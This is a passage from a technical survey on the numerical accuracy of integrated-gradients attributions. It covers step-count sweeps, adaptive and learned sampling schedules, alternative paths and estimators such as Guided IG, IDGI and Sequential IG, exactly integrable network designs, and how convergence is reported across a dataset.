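In experiments on medical exam questions, Achara and colleagues masked the highest-ranked token and measured the effect, so the order of the tokens mattered most. For Llama-2-7B, they required repeated calculations to share at least 75% of the top 20 tokens on average, and to agree at least 80% of the time on which answer option received the most attribution. A single calculation with 1,024 reference prompts and 1,024 random samples failed the ranking checks, but the average of three such calculations passed.

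For their denser integrals on synthetic questions, they also required an overlap of at least 0.80 between the top three tokens. An overlap of three items can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so this threshold requires all three tokens to match. Stating how many items may differ is clearer for such short lists.

### Step counts from published sweeps

In a step sweep, researchers repeat the calculation at several values of m on a sample of inputs, then choose one value for the whole study. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yingming Wang and Pepa Atanasova tested values from 100 to 1,500 steps on 100 examples from each of three reasoning datasets, using the embedding of the end-of-text token as the baseline. They chose 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen. They suggest that differences in architecture may explain Qwen's slower convergence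 but didn't test this.

Wang and Atanasova judged convergence from the shape of the residual curve and stated no numerical tolerance. The curve can flatten while the residual is still nonzero, so a flat curve shows only that more steps would not reduce it much further. Because the study then used only the five most important words of each input, comparing the top five words at 500 and 1,000 steps would have been a more direct test. The chosen m also required a lot of computation, because the method computes a separate integral for each token of the model's answer. At 500 steps, a three-token answer requires 1,500 gradient evaluations.

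*GNN-VIEW* used far fewer steps for its weather model. The browser tool uses 4 by default to keep waiting times short. Since the completeness gap at 4 steps sometimes exceeded 5%, the paper recommends 8 steps for users who run the tool on their own GPU.

So few steps may suffice partly because the model copies each variable's previous value directly to its output and adds a correction. The copied part is linear, so even one step integrates it exactly.

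*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* tests different numbers of steps on two networks. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the residual was already below 1% of the output difference at 8 steps. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with the average ImageNet image as baseline, the residual for the class "pill bottle" was 1.8% at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. At 512 steps, the residual varied by class from 0.05% for "mailbag" to 1.1% for "convertible". These figures are for averages over the images of a class, in which errors of opposite sign cancel, so the residual may be larger for a single image.

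| Model | Data | Criterion | Steps chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | 100 examples from each of three reasoning datasets | Average residual levels off | 500 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Same | Same | 1,000 |
| Weather-forecasting graph network | 50 random and 50 badly predicted targets | Gap of at most 5%; results stable when m doubles | 4 by default, 8 on a local GPU |
| Small network for handwritten digits | 1,012 images of the digit 3 | Small residual; same top-ranked paths as at 512 steps | 64 |
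| ViT-B/16 | 50 photographs of pill bottles | Residual of the class average | 512 |

The networks, baselines, outputs and criteria all differ between the rows, so none of these numbers is a safe default for another study. A sweep is still useful for choosing the starting value and the cap. The stopping rule can then handle inputs that need more steps than those in the sample.

### Refining only the inputs that need it

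When most inputs converge early, raising m for all of them wastes most of the added gradients. Per-input refinement runs everything at a moderate m and repeats only the calculations that fail. Achara and colleagues did this with the 128 reference prompts for one synthetic question, each of which needs its own integral. They used 512 points for 123 references and 2,048 for the other five:

123 × 512 + 5 × 2,048 = 73,216

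Using 2,048 points for all 128 references would have taken 262,144 evaluations, so the refined calculation used 27.9% of that number. Achara and colleagues didn't run the uniform version, so the saving at equal accuracy is unknown. The 123 references computed with fewer points would probably have had smaller errors with 2,048. If the study didn't need that extra accuracy, 262,144 overstates how many evaluations a uniform calculation would have required.

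The count also includes only the points used in the final result. If the five refined references first had a 512-point run that was discarded, the total is 75,776, and other checks add to it. A firmer baseline is 512 points for every reference, which takes 65,536 evaluations. Refining the five worst cases raised the final count 12% above that.

The decision to refine should use both tests of the stopping rule, because inputs with cancelling errors would otherwise never get more steps.

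Refinement can go further and add points only on the difficult part of a path. *Neural Network Path Optimization for Finding Transition States* (2026) does this in chemistry, where it integrates along the path of a reaction to find its energy barrier. The procedure, called PadaQuad, works as follows:

1. Split the path into intervals and evaluate the integrand at nine points in each.
2. Apply two rules of different accuracy to the same points. The difference between their results estimates the interval's error.
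3. Keep the intervals that meet the tolerance and cut the others in half.
4. Evaluate all the new halves together on the GPU, and repeat until every interval passes or reaches a maximum number of splits.
5. Test the accepted intervals once more against the final integral, and mark the result as not converged if any fails.

One of the integrals in this work is a vector of gradients, and the error test uses the length of the error vector. The same test would suit integrated gradients, because errors in different features can't cancel each other when the length is computed. The method would place more points in a narrow transition without requiring small steps on the rest of the path. It can still miss a spike that falls between all the initial points, because both rules would then sample only the flat part of the curve and give the same estimate.

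### Batches save memory

Libraries usually compute the gradients at many points in parallel. According to Captum's *FAQ*, the software makes one copy of the input for each step, and these copies often need more memory than the GPU has. A 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph takes 0.6 MB in 32-bit numbers, so 512 copies take 308 MB, and the network's intermediate values usually take much more.

Captum's `internal_batch_size` setting splits the copies into batches and processes them one after another. With a batch size of 32, the GPU holds 32 copies at a time and works through 16 batches. Captum adds up the weighted gradients from all the batches, so the result is the same apart from rounding. The calculation still needs 512 gradient evaluations, but it usually takes somewhat longer because small batches use the GPU less efficiently. Captum therefore recommends the largest batch that fits in memory.

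Running out of memory is therefore not a reason to lower m. Batching also works with per-input refinement if the code collects the failed inputs after each round and processes them together.

### Where extra points do the most good

Another way to save gradients is to place a fixed number of points unevenly, with more of them where the gradient changes quickly. Suppose we divide the path into intervals of equal width w, and let Vⱼ be the total variation of the slope in interval j. If the interval gets mⱼ points, the bound for the left and right rules becomes

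|error| ≤ w (V₁/m₁ + V₂/m₂ + …)

Adding a point to interval j lowers its term in the bound by about wVⱼ/mⱼ². At the best allocation, this reduction is the same in every interval, because otherwise moving a point from one interval to another would lower the bound. So mⱼ should be proportional to √Vⱼ, which gives an interval with four times the variation twice as many points. The variation is unknown in advance, and methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

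### Bhat and Raychowdhury's two stages

*Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) uses a two-stage method that places more steps where the model's output changes more. The first stage divides the path into n equal intervals and computes the class probability at their boundaries, which takes n + 1 forward passes and no gradients. Each interval then receives a share of the m steps proportional to the square root of its change in probability. The second stage spaces the steps evenly within each interval, computes the interval's attributions and sums them across intervals.

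Suppose the four quarters of a path account for 81%, 9%, 9% and 1% of the change in output. Dividing 160 steps in proportion to the square roots (0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1) gives 90, 30, 30 and 10. Dividing them in proportion to the change itself would give 130, 14, 14 and 2. Bhat and Raychowdhury tried the proportional version and switched to the square root because flat intervals received almost no steps. If the variation of the slope is proportional to the change in output, the square root also minimises the bound above.

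They tested the method on InceptionV3 with ImageNet photographs. It needed 2.7 times fewer steps than even spacing to reduce the absolute residual to 0.02, and 3.6 times fewer to reduce it to 0.005. The calculation was 2.6 and 3.6 times faster, respectively, including the first stage, which took between 0.2% and 3.2% of the time. The residual grew again with more than eight intervals because some intervals received too few steps.

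The comparison used an evenly spaced sum that weights all gradients equally, so the gain over the trapezoid or Gauss–Legendre rule could be smaller. Accuracy was also measured by the residual, which this allocation favours. Miglani and colleagues found that much of an Inception-v3 heatmap comes from the plateau, so wider spacing there can lower the residual while making individual attributions less accurate.

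### RiemannOpt's learned schedule

RiemannOpt, the method of Swain and Singhi, looks at the gradients of individual features and computes one set of points for all inputs:

1. Take 200 correctly classified images and compute gradients at 128 evenly spaced points on each path.
2. For every feature, estimate how fast its contribution changes between neighbouring points, and take the absolute value.
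3. Average these rates over features and images to get a single curve D(α) for the model.
4. Search for the points that minimise the error estimate ½ Σ D(αᵢ)(αᵢ₊₁ − αᵢ)². The search uses Powell's method, which needs no derivatives of the estimate.
5. Use the resulting points for every other image.

With many points, the minimum again follows a square-root rule, because the density of the points becomes proportional to √D(α). The first step takes 25,600 gradient evaluations, which is 4% of the 640,000 needed to explain 40,000 images with 16 points each. It therefore adds little computation for a large dataset, but for a handful of images it takes far more than the explanations themselves.

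The table sets RiemannOpt's relative residuals on InceptionV3 beside those given earlier for evenly spaced points.

| Points | Even spacing | RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% | 40.4% |
| 32 | 37.4% | 22.3% |
| 64 | 16.6% | 12.3% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

The learned points help most when there are few of them. With 16, they do almost as well as 32 evenly spaced points, but both are still far too inaccurate for most uses. At 128, the advantage has nearly disappeared. Swain and Singhi report a fourfold saving for a variant whose path sharpens a blurred image, where 16 learned points matched 64 evenly spaced ones.

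The advantage may fade because less of the error cancels when the points are unevenly spaced. With even spacing, the left rule's errors where the slope rises offset its errors where the slope falls, leaving only a term that depends on the two ends. Uneven spacing weights the rises and falls differently. The estimate that RiemannOpt minimises contains absolute values, so it doesn't include this cancellation. The learned points may still give more accurate values for individual features at 128 points, but the residual doesn't measure that.

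### Adaptive sampling for Integrated Decision Gradients

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) develops its sampling scheme for a different attribution method, which shares the paper's name and is abbreviated IDG. IDG multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output along the path before summing, so stretches where the output is flat contribute almost nothing.

The sampling scheme first computes the logit at N evenly spaced positions along the path. It then divides M gradient evaluations among the intervals between these positions, in proportion to how much the logit rises in each, and spaces them evenly within each interval. Walker and colleagues recommend N = M, based on a test with 10 images. In one example with 50 samples, 31 fell in the first fifth of the path, and the heatmap looked as good as one from 600 evenly spaced steps. This was a visual judgement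 of a single image, so it doesn't establish a twelvefold reduction in steps in general.

The shares here are proportional to the change, without the square root. With M = 50, an interval with less than 1% of the rise gets no samples after rounding. This does little harm to IDG, which gives flat intervals almost no weight, but ordinary integrated gradients need those intervals because individual features may make contributions there that cancel in the total. When Walker and colleagues applied the scheme to ordinary integrated gradients on ResNet-101, the insertion score rose from 0.513 to 0.532 and the deletion score fell from 0.167 to 0.146. These scores measure how the prediction responds when pixels are added or removed in order of attribution, not integration error. Both changes are improvements, though Walker and colleagues consider them minor.

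IDG's results also can't replace ordinary integrated gradients, because they generally don't add up to the output difference. For F(x) = x/2 between 0 and 1, the gradient and the slope along the path are both ½, so IDG gives ¼ while the output changes by ½. This function is a counterexample to Walker and colleagues' argument that IDG satisfies completeness when F never decreases. The usual residual therefore can't show whether an IDG calculation has converged, and the only way to test this is to compare runs.

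*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) later compared IDG with other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The paper's own method, which averages the model's output over noisy versions of the input, clearly outperformed IDG and the other methods on both measures that use the signs of the attributions. The comparison measures heatmap quality, so it doesn't show how accurately adaptive sampling approximates an integral.

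### When a learned schedule misses a transition

A schedule learned on other inputs fails when a new input has a transition narrower than the gaps between the schedule's points in that part of the path. Suppose a schedule places 40 of its 50 points in the first 30% of the path and 10 in the rest, using the midpoint rule in each part. The output is the steep sigmoid used earlier, centred at one of two positions, and most of its rise occurs within 2% of the path. The table gives the percentage of the output change that each schedule recovers.

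| Centre of the transition | 50 evenly spaced points | Learned schedule |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.15 | 114% | 100% |
| α = 0.80 | 86% | 9% |

The learned schedule is nearly perfect when the transition falls where its steps are concentrated, but useless otherwise. Swain and Singhi argue that one schedule suits a whole dataset because the curves for individual ImageNet images looked similar. They attribute the curves' shape mainly to the path and to the model's training, which included random changes in brightness. A different baseline, a switch from logits to probabilities or an unusually dark photograph could move the transition. A minority of images with shifted transitions would hardly affect an average over 200 images. The 128 pilot points also can't precisely locate a change that takes up less than about 0.8% of the path.

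Bhat and Raychowdhury's first stage adapts to each input, so it would find the late transition in the table. But it compares the output only at the interval boundaries. If the output rises and falls back within one interval, the measured change is zero and the interval gets almost no steps. The same happens when two features have steep but opposite effects, as in h(x₁) − h(x₂).

A learned schedule is therefore safest as the first attempt in the stopping rule. In the example above, the missed transition leaves a residual of 91%, which would trigger a finer, evenly spaced run. Comparing the attributions with those from an evenly spaced run also catches errors that cancel out, provided the evenly spaced points are close enough together to resolve the transition.

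## Changing the path, the estimator or the network

Adding steps or placing them better brings the result closer to the exact integrated gradients. Other proposals replace the straight path, the formula that credits features at each step, or the network itself. Most of these changes define different attributions, so a lower residual doesn't mean the original attributions have become more accurate.

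### Curved paths

A different path between the same endpoints can divide the same total differently among the features, so it defines a new attribution, however quickly its integral converges. Completeness doesn't help to choose between paths. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, the attributions add up to the correct total for any differentiable mechanism that the user assumes to link the features, even if that mechanism is wrong.

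Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, designed a path to remove the speckle in heatmaps of photographs. In one of their examples, the output hardly changed after α = 0.3 on the straight path, but the gradients stayed large and could build up on irrelevant pixels. Their path puts off large gradients for as long as possible:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point, starting from the baseline.
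2. Among the features that haven't yet reached their value in the input, pick those with the smallest absolute partial derivatives, such as the lowest 10%.
3. Move only those features towards their final values, and credit each with its partial derivative times its change in value.
4. Repeat until every feature has arrived.

For F = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the partial derivatives at the baseline are 2 and 0. x₂ has the smaller one, so it moves first. The output doesn't change, so x₂ gets an attribution of 0. Then x₁ moves with a partial derivative of 2 + 1 = 3 and gets an attribution of 3. On the straight path, x₁ gets 2.5 and x₂ gets 0.5. Both pairs of attributions add up to 3, and more steps won't bring the two pairs closer together.

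The step count also affects the path. According to Kapishnikov and colleagues, the result approaches the true value of their method as the number of steps grows and the chosen fraction of features shrinks. Runs with m and 2m steps can thus follow different paths. The difference between their results reflects both the change of path and the integration error, while the residual measures only the integration error.

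The method is slower on a GPU than ordinary integrated gradients with the same number of steps, because each gradient determines the next point, so the steps for one input can't run in parallel. With n features, the path can also be up to √n times as long as the straight line. Returning the path to the straight line at chosen anchor points limits the detour, and adding more anchors moves the result closer to ordinary integrated gradients.

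Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, noticed that the method's heatmaps looked starkly different on a CPU and a GPU. A likely cause is the selection in the second step, where a rounding difference can change which features fall in the lowest 10% and so alter every later point on the path.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) control the order in which parts of an image appear. They use a singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into components, then add the largest first, so broad shapes usually appear before fine texture. Switching components on abruptly would make the path jump, so each fades in over 40% of the path. Fading each in over the whole path would give the straight line. The researchers stress that although the decomposition is optimal for approximating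 the image with few components, this doesn't guarantee faithful attributions.

Other methods also change the total. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) starts at the input and takes k gradient steps of size η, each of which makes the network's internal representation more like that of an example from another class. The final point becomes the baseline. Doubling k at the same η therefore moves the baseline instead of refining the sum, so a convergence check would have to halve η too. Murphy and Shrestha also change the function, by integrating the model's average response to a distribution of inputs instead of its output at single points.

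### Paths for text

Halfway along a straight path, every word in a sentence is a blend of its own embedding and the baseline's. The blended sentence may mean something quite different from the original. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) avoids this by changing one word at a time. For each word, the baseline is the sentence with only that word replaced by a mask token, and a straight path restores the word while the others stay fixed.

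This gives every word its own integral, and the attributions for the coordinates of word i add up to F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ), where x̄ⁱ is the sentence with word i masked. These totals don't generally add up to the output difference between the sentence and a fully masked one. For F = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 1, so each feature gets an attribution of 1. The attributions sum to 2, but the output rises by only 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

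Enguehard measured the gap between the sum of the attributions and the usual output difference for the language model BERT on sentences from film reviews. The log-odds score measures how the prediction changes when the 20% of words with the highest attributions are masked. A lower score is better because it means the prediction weakened more.

| Method | Steps | Gap | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
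| Integrated gradients | 50 | 0.304 | −0.981 |
| Integrated gradients | 250 | 0.055 | −0.999 |
| Sequential | 10 | 4.93 | −1.14 |
| Sequential | 50 | 4.82 | −1.19 |

For ordinary integrated gradients, the gap is a residual that shrinks about as fast as 1/m. For the sequential method, the gap mostly reflects the different totals, so adding steps won't remove it. A valid convergence check would compare each word's summed attributions with F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ) before the method's final step rescales the scores.

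The sentences averaged about 25 words, so 50 steps per word come to about 1,250 gradient evaluations per sentence. Ten steps per word took about as much computation as 250 ordinary steps and still gave a better log-odds score. Longer texts are slow to process, and 2,000 full-length film reviews took around five days for BERT on one GPU.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, address a different problem. Points on a straight line between two embeddings may be far from any real word. The method places evenly spaced points on the line and finds the vocabulary words nearest to each. It chooses one of these words per point, then adjusts the word's coordinates so that each coordinate moves in only one direction between baseline and input. An earlier method, Discretized Integrated Gradients, also steps through words but doesn't keep them close to the line.

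The path near the line had smaller residuals. Its median relative residual was between 15% and 31% across sentiment and question-answering tests, compared with 30% to 110% for the earlier method. Even 15% is three times the 5% target of Sundararajan and colleagues. The comparison didn't include the straight line, so it doesn't show whether stepping through words makes the integral easier or harder to approximate. With 30 steps, the calculation took six times as long as ordinary integrated gradients.

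Adding more words changes the path, so it isn't a clean convergence test. Inserting midpoints between the existing words refines the sum on the same path. Sinha Roy and Kundu did this once in all their experiments.

Sinha Roy and Kundu's better explanation scores may come partly from their baseline, since they used a mask token, whereas the earlier method normally uses padding. Enguehard found that the mask token also greatly improved ordinary integrated gradients. With that baseline, ordinary integrated gradients had better log-odds scores in Enguehard's tests than the word-based path had in Sinha Roy and Kundu's, on five of the six model and dataset pairs the studies share. This is only suggestive, since the studies may have used different samples and model versions.

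### Crediting the observed output change

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, keep the path and change how each step divides its credit. Their method, Important Direction Gradient Integration, works with the straight line or any other path. Consider the step from xⱼ to xⱼ₊₁, and let g be the gradient at xⱼ. The output changes by

dⱼ = F(xⱼ₊₁) − F(xⱼ)

Ordinary integrated gradients multiply gᵢ by the actual movement of feature i. IDGI uses a hypothetical movement in the direction of the gradient, just long enough to change the output by dⱼ. Moving a distance c in that direction changes the output by about c‖g‖, so c = dⱼ/‖g‖. Feature i then moves by cgᵢ/‖g‖ = dⱼgᵢ/‖g‖². Multiplying by gᵢ and adding up the steps gives

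IDGIᵢ = Σⱼ dⱼ gᵢ²/‖g‖²

The fractions gᵢ²/‖g‖² sum to 1 over the features, so the attributions from each step sum to exactly dⱼ. The changes dⱼ sum to F(x) − F(x′) because the intermediate outputs cancel. The residual is therefore zero for any number of steps, apart from rounding.

IDGI doesn't estimate ordinary integrated gradients. In Captum's example ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) at (3, 1), the exact integrated gradients are 1.5 and −0.5, but IDGI approaches 0.5 and 0.5. IDGI squares the partial derivatives, which have the same size wherever the output changes. Squaring removes their signs, so x₂ gets a positive attribution although it lowers the output. For the linear function x₁ + 2x₂ on a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), IDGI gives 0.2 to x₁ and 0.8 to x₂, even though x₂ stays at 0 along the whole path.

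Crediting features that don't change along the path could help with a black baseline, where ordinary integrated gradients always give black pixels zero attribution. But the resulting heatmap can't be read as a more accurate version of the ordinary one. Yang and colleagues say they aim to reduce explanation noise, not numerical error. They also acknowledge that IDGI fails linearity, meaning its attributions for a weighted sum of two models aren't the weighted sum of the attributions for each.

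IDGI has its own limit as the steps shrink, but its residual is zero however far it is from that limit. Suppose F = h(x₁) + 0.1x₂, where h is the steep sigmoid centred at 0.503, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). Both methods in the table take the gradient at the start of each step.

| Method | Attributions, 20 steps | Limit for many steps | Residual, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2.29, 0.10 | 1.00, 0.10 | 1.29 |
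| IDGI | 0.65, 0.45 | 1.01, 0.09 | 0 |

Between α = 0.45 and α = 0.50, the output rises by 0.36, almost entirely because of x₁. At 0.45 the sigmoid is still nearly flat, so the gradient there comes mostly from x₂, and IDGI attributes the whole rise to x₂. Ordinary integrated gradients are also badly wrong with these 20 points, but the error shows up in their residual.

Singhi and Kumari expected IDGI to be sensitive to the step count because the relation c = dⱼ/‖g‖ is a first-order Taylor approximation, which holds only if the output changes little within a step. They tested ten image classifiers on 33,000 to 39,000 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs per model, using 8 to 128 steps. The table shows InceptionV3's insertion scores, which are higher when the highest-ranked pixels restore the prediction quickly.

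| Steps | Integrated gradients | With IDGI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.111 | 0.195 |
| 32 | 0.129 | 0.382 |
| 64 | 0.133 | 0.409 |
| 128 | 0.135 | 0.419 |

IDGI scored higher than ordinary integrated gradients at every step count, but its score depended more on the number of steps. It rose by 0.224 between 8 and 128 steps, compared with 0.024 for integrated gradients. Someone who used only 8 steps because the residual was zero would have got less than half the score that IDGI reached at 128.

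On other networks, 128 steps may still be too few. For ResNet152V2, Singhi and Kumari measured how well the classifier recognised images as they revealed the highest-ranked regions. With IDGI, this score was 0.217 at 32 steps, 0.254 at 64 and 0.345 at 128, so it was still rising quickly. Ordinary integrated gradients scored higher each time, at 0.305, 0.322 and 0.352. On MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2, IDGI also lowered most scores when applied to a path that gradually sharpens a blurred image. The original claim of consistent improvement therefore held for most but not all combinations of model and method.

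A stable score doesn't prove convergence either. The insertion score of ordinary integrated gradients barely changed between 32 and 128 steps, but Swain and Singhi found that the residual on the same architecture was still falling steeply over that range.

### Exact shares for layers

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) uses observed output changes to find where in a language model a token's probability arises. It divides the probability among the layers instead of the input words. The method passes the hidden state after each chosen layer, a vector h, directly to the model's final normalisation and output layers, skipping any layers in between. These give a probability f(h) for the token.

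A path runs in straight segments from a baseline vector through these hidden states in order, and the integral over each segment is attributed to the layer where the segment ends. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral for layer j is exactly f(hⱼ) − f(hⱼ₋₁). Nguyen splits the segment into m steps and adds up the change in f over each step. The intermediate values cancel, so the sum is the same difference.

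For a layer's share, the default method exactly calculates the quantity that the gradient integral approximates, and it needs no gradients. On the 1-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B, the totals were identical at m = 4 and m = 64 up to rounding, while a sum of gradients had an error of order 1/m. Even m = 1 would give the same shares, because the points inside a segment don't affect the answer. A zero residual therefore can't test whether those points capture the path.

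The grid matters again if a user divides a layer's share among the coordinates of the hidden vector. Nguyen describes IDGI's weights as gᵢΔᵢ/(g·Δ), where Δ is the movement in one step, but Yang and colleagues' algorithm uses gᵢ²/‖g‖². Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the choice affects individual coordinates but not the layer's total. With the weights gᵢΔᵢ/(g·Δ), the attributions approach ordinary integrated gradients as the steps shrink, and the residual is zero at every m.

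For h(x₁) − h(x₂) + x₃/2 with 20 steps, those weights leave the first two attributions at 2.29 and −2.29 instead of 1 and −1. Forcing the sum to be correct removes the mismatch that would reveal an error, but it doesn't correct the individual attributions. The weights also become very large when g·Δ is close to zero.

IG-Lens measures what the output layers can decode directly from a hidden state. It omits the effects of later attention and feed-forward layers, so it does not capture a layer's total effect on the prediction. Nguyen accepts this limitation to get an exact sum. The shares also depend on which layers the user selects, because each selected layer's share includes the contributions of the skipped layers just before it.

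### Weighting parts of the path

Some variants keep the straight path but multiply the gradient at each position by a weight w(α). If s(α) is the slope of the output along the path, the attributions then add up to ∫₀¹ w(α)s(α) dα. As m grows, the usual residual approaches

∫₀¹ (w(α) − 1)s(α) dα

Path-weighted variants define different attributions from integrated gradients and generally do not satisfy completeness. Their completeness error can be zero for a particular input by coincidence, but it is zero for every function only if the weight is 1 along the whole path.

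Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, weight the gradients along the path by averaging over baselines. They draw a random position s on the path, use the point there as the baseline, and compute integrated gradients from that point to the input. The integral includes only the gradients between s and 1, so the average weight of the gradient at α is G(α), the probability that s is at most α. If every position is equally likely, G(α) = α.

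The attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the sampled baselines. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, that average is ½, so the attributions add up to ½ even with infinitely many steps. The standard residual would settle at −½, which could be mistaken for a sign of a fault in the code. A correct check must use the average output over the sampled baselines, which is also an integral and needs enough points to approximate well.

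Kamalov and colleagues prove that the weights reduce variance under a specific model of noise. They treat the gradient as a fixed signal plus white noise that is independent at every position and equally strong along the whole path. The variance of an attribution is then proportional to ∫w(α)² dα. The integral is 1 for ordinary integrated gradients and ⅓ for w(α) = α. Simulations with three simple functions and artificial noise gave variance ratios of 0.33 to 0.34.

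But the weights also shrink the signal. If the gradient's signal is constant, the attribution halves while its standard deviation falls only to 1/√3, or 58%, of its original value, so the noise rises by about 15% relative to the attribution. Halving every ordinary attribution would reduce the variance further, to ¼, without improving the heatmap.

This method may also give too little weight to the wrong part of the path when the noise is real. The weight α suppresses gradients near the baseline and keeps those near the input. On Inception-v3, Miglani and colleagues found that most of the output change happens early on the path and that there is more noise later. The method would therefore give the smallest weights to the informative part and the largest to the noisier end.

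The paper also shows that a regular sum with the weight G(α) has an error of order 1/m for smooth functions, whereas averaging over m random baselines has an error of order 1/√m. The weighted sum therefore converges faster than random sampling of the same attribution, but not faster than ordinary integrated gradients, whose simplest sums already converge at 1/m on such functions.

### Networks without bias terms

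Instead of changing the attribution, one can build a network for which the integral is exact at a small, known step count. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* does this by removing the bias, the constant that each layer adds to its result. The network's output then scales with its input, because matrix multiplication, ReLU, average pooling and max pooling all have this property:

F(αx) = αF(x)

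Differentiating both sides of F(αx) = αF(x) with respect to xᵢ and dividing by α gives ∂ᵢF(αx) = ∂ᵢF(x), where ∂ᵢF is the partial derivative for feature i. The gradient is therefore constant along the path from zero, and a single gradient evaluation gives the exact attribution, xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x).

A more general version covers functions with F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for k ≥ 1. Their gradient at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x, and integrating αᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 gives 1/k, so one gradient is again enough and the attribution is xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x)/k. LayerNorm with a negligible ε doesn't qualify, because rescaling its input leaves its output unchanged (k = 0).

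Removing the biases and retraining on ImageNet lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels. It fell from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16 and from 92.56% to 91.12% for a version of ResNet-50. The losses are small, but ResNet-50 made about a fifth more errors.

The saving is largest when training itself uses attributions, for example to penalise a model for relying on unwanted features, because every training step then needs new attributions. In a test on health-survey data, expected gradients needed about 32 random samples per input to match the results of the single exact gradient. Training ResNet-50 with 32 samples would take about 130 times as long.

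The exact formula requires a baseline of zeros and an output such as a logit, since softmax breaks the scaling. A network without biases also returns 0 whenever its input is all zeros, which may not suit every task.

### Polynomial networks

Polynomial networks allow any baseline. If F is a polynomial of degree d in its inputs, each partial derivative has degree at most d − 1. On a straight path every input is a linear function of α, so the derivative is also a polynomial in α of degree at most d − 1. Gauss–Legendre with m points is exact up to degree 2m − 1. It is therefore enough that

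2m − 1 ≥ d − 1, or m ≥ d/2

The rule needs at most d/2 points, rounded up, so a cubic function needs two. This guarantee covers each feature's attribution separately, whereas a zero residual can also occur when errors in different features cancel in the total.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* builds such a model from GIN, a standard graph network. The model uses the quadratic activation described earlier and replaces the usual normalisation with a learned scaling factor for each coordinate. Each extra block can double the number of points needed, from 8 for the paper's four blocks to 128 for eight and 512 for ten. Repeated squaring can also make the values inside the network very large, which is another reason to keep it shallow.

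The table compares the accuracy of the two networks over ten training runs each. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Dataset | GIN | Polynomial | Epochs, GIN | Epochs, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (synthetic graph) | 97.29% | 96.43% | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 89.90% | 89.85% | 500 | 1,000 |
| BACE (molecules) | 83.62% | 84.34% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graph-SST2 (text) | 90.95% | 90.23% | 20 | 20 |
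| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 81.78% | 80.98% | 100 | 800 |

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every dataset, but the polynomial network trained for two to eight times as many epochs on three of the five. The tests cover only small graph networks, so they don't show whether a large image or language model would lose as little accuracy.

The exact rule and ordinary integrated gradients estimate the same attributions. In the study's tests on the same polynomial networks, they did almost equally well at identifying the nodes that the predictions depended on, with the ordinary version using 50 points. The exact rule's benefit in these tests was that it needed a smaller, known number of gradient evaluations.

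Neither design directly helps with a model already in use, because the attributions would explain the retrained network instead. If the existing model is a ReLU network, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method of locating every kink gives its exact attributions without retraining.

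## Reporting convergence over a dataset

The converged share is the fraction of the N inputs in a dataset that pass a stopping rule.

Readers need the tolerance, step count and quadrature rule to interpret a result such as "94% of inputs converged". They also need the baseline, the output (logit or probability) and the number format, because changing any of these can change the percentage for the same model and inputs.

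The number format is easy to leave out of a report, but it can change the gradients. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compared gradients in BF16 and 32-bit arithmetic in Gemma-4-12B, a model that reads text and images. On prompts with CT scans, the median cosine similarity between the two sets of gradients was only 0.02 and 0.01 in the two lowest blocks of the network, but at least 0.98 in blocks 4 to 6. The low-block gradients were so sensitive that random noise of size 0.0001 left only three of ten test gradients with a similarity above 0.9, and BF16 changes the model's internal values by 0.3% to 1.3%.

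Attributions to the input embeddings depend on gradients that pass back through those lowest blocks, so a BF16 calculation on such prompts could be wrong however many steps it uses. This is an inference, since the comparison covered single gradients and not path integrals.

An accurate output in BF16 does not mean that its gradients are accurate. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) found, for two image generators, much larger relative errors in a derivative of the output than in the output itself. A report should therefore give the number format used for the gradients as well as for the output difference.

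### Which inputs belong in the denominator

N should include every input that the study tried to explain. Inputs with undefined residuals count as failures, but a count based on the test "residual > tolerance" misses them, because in most programming languages that test is false for an undefined value.

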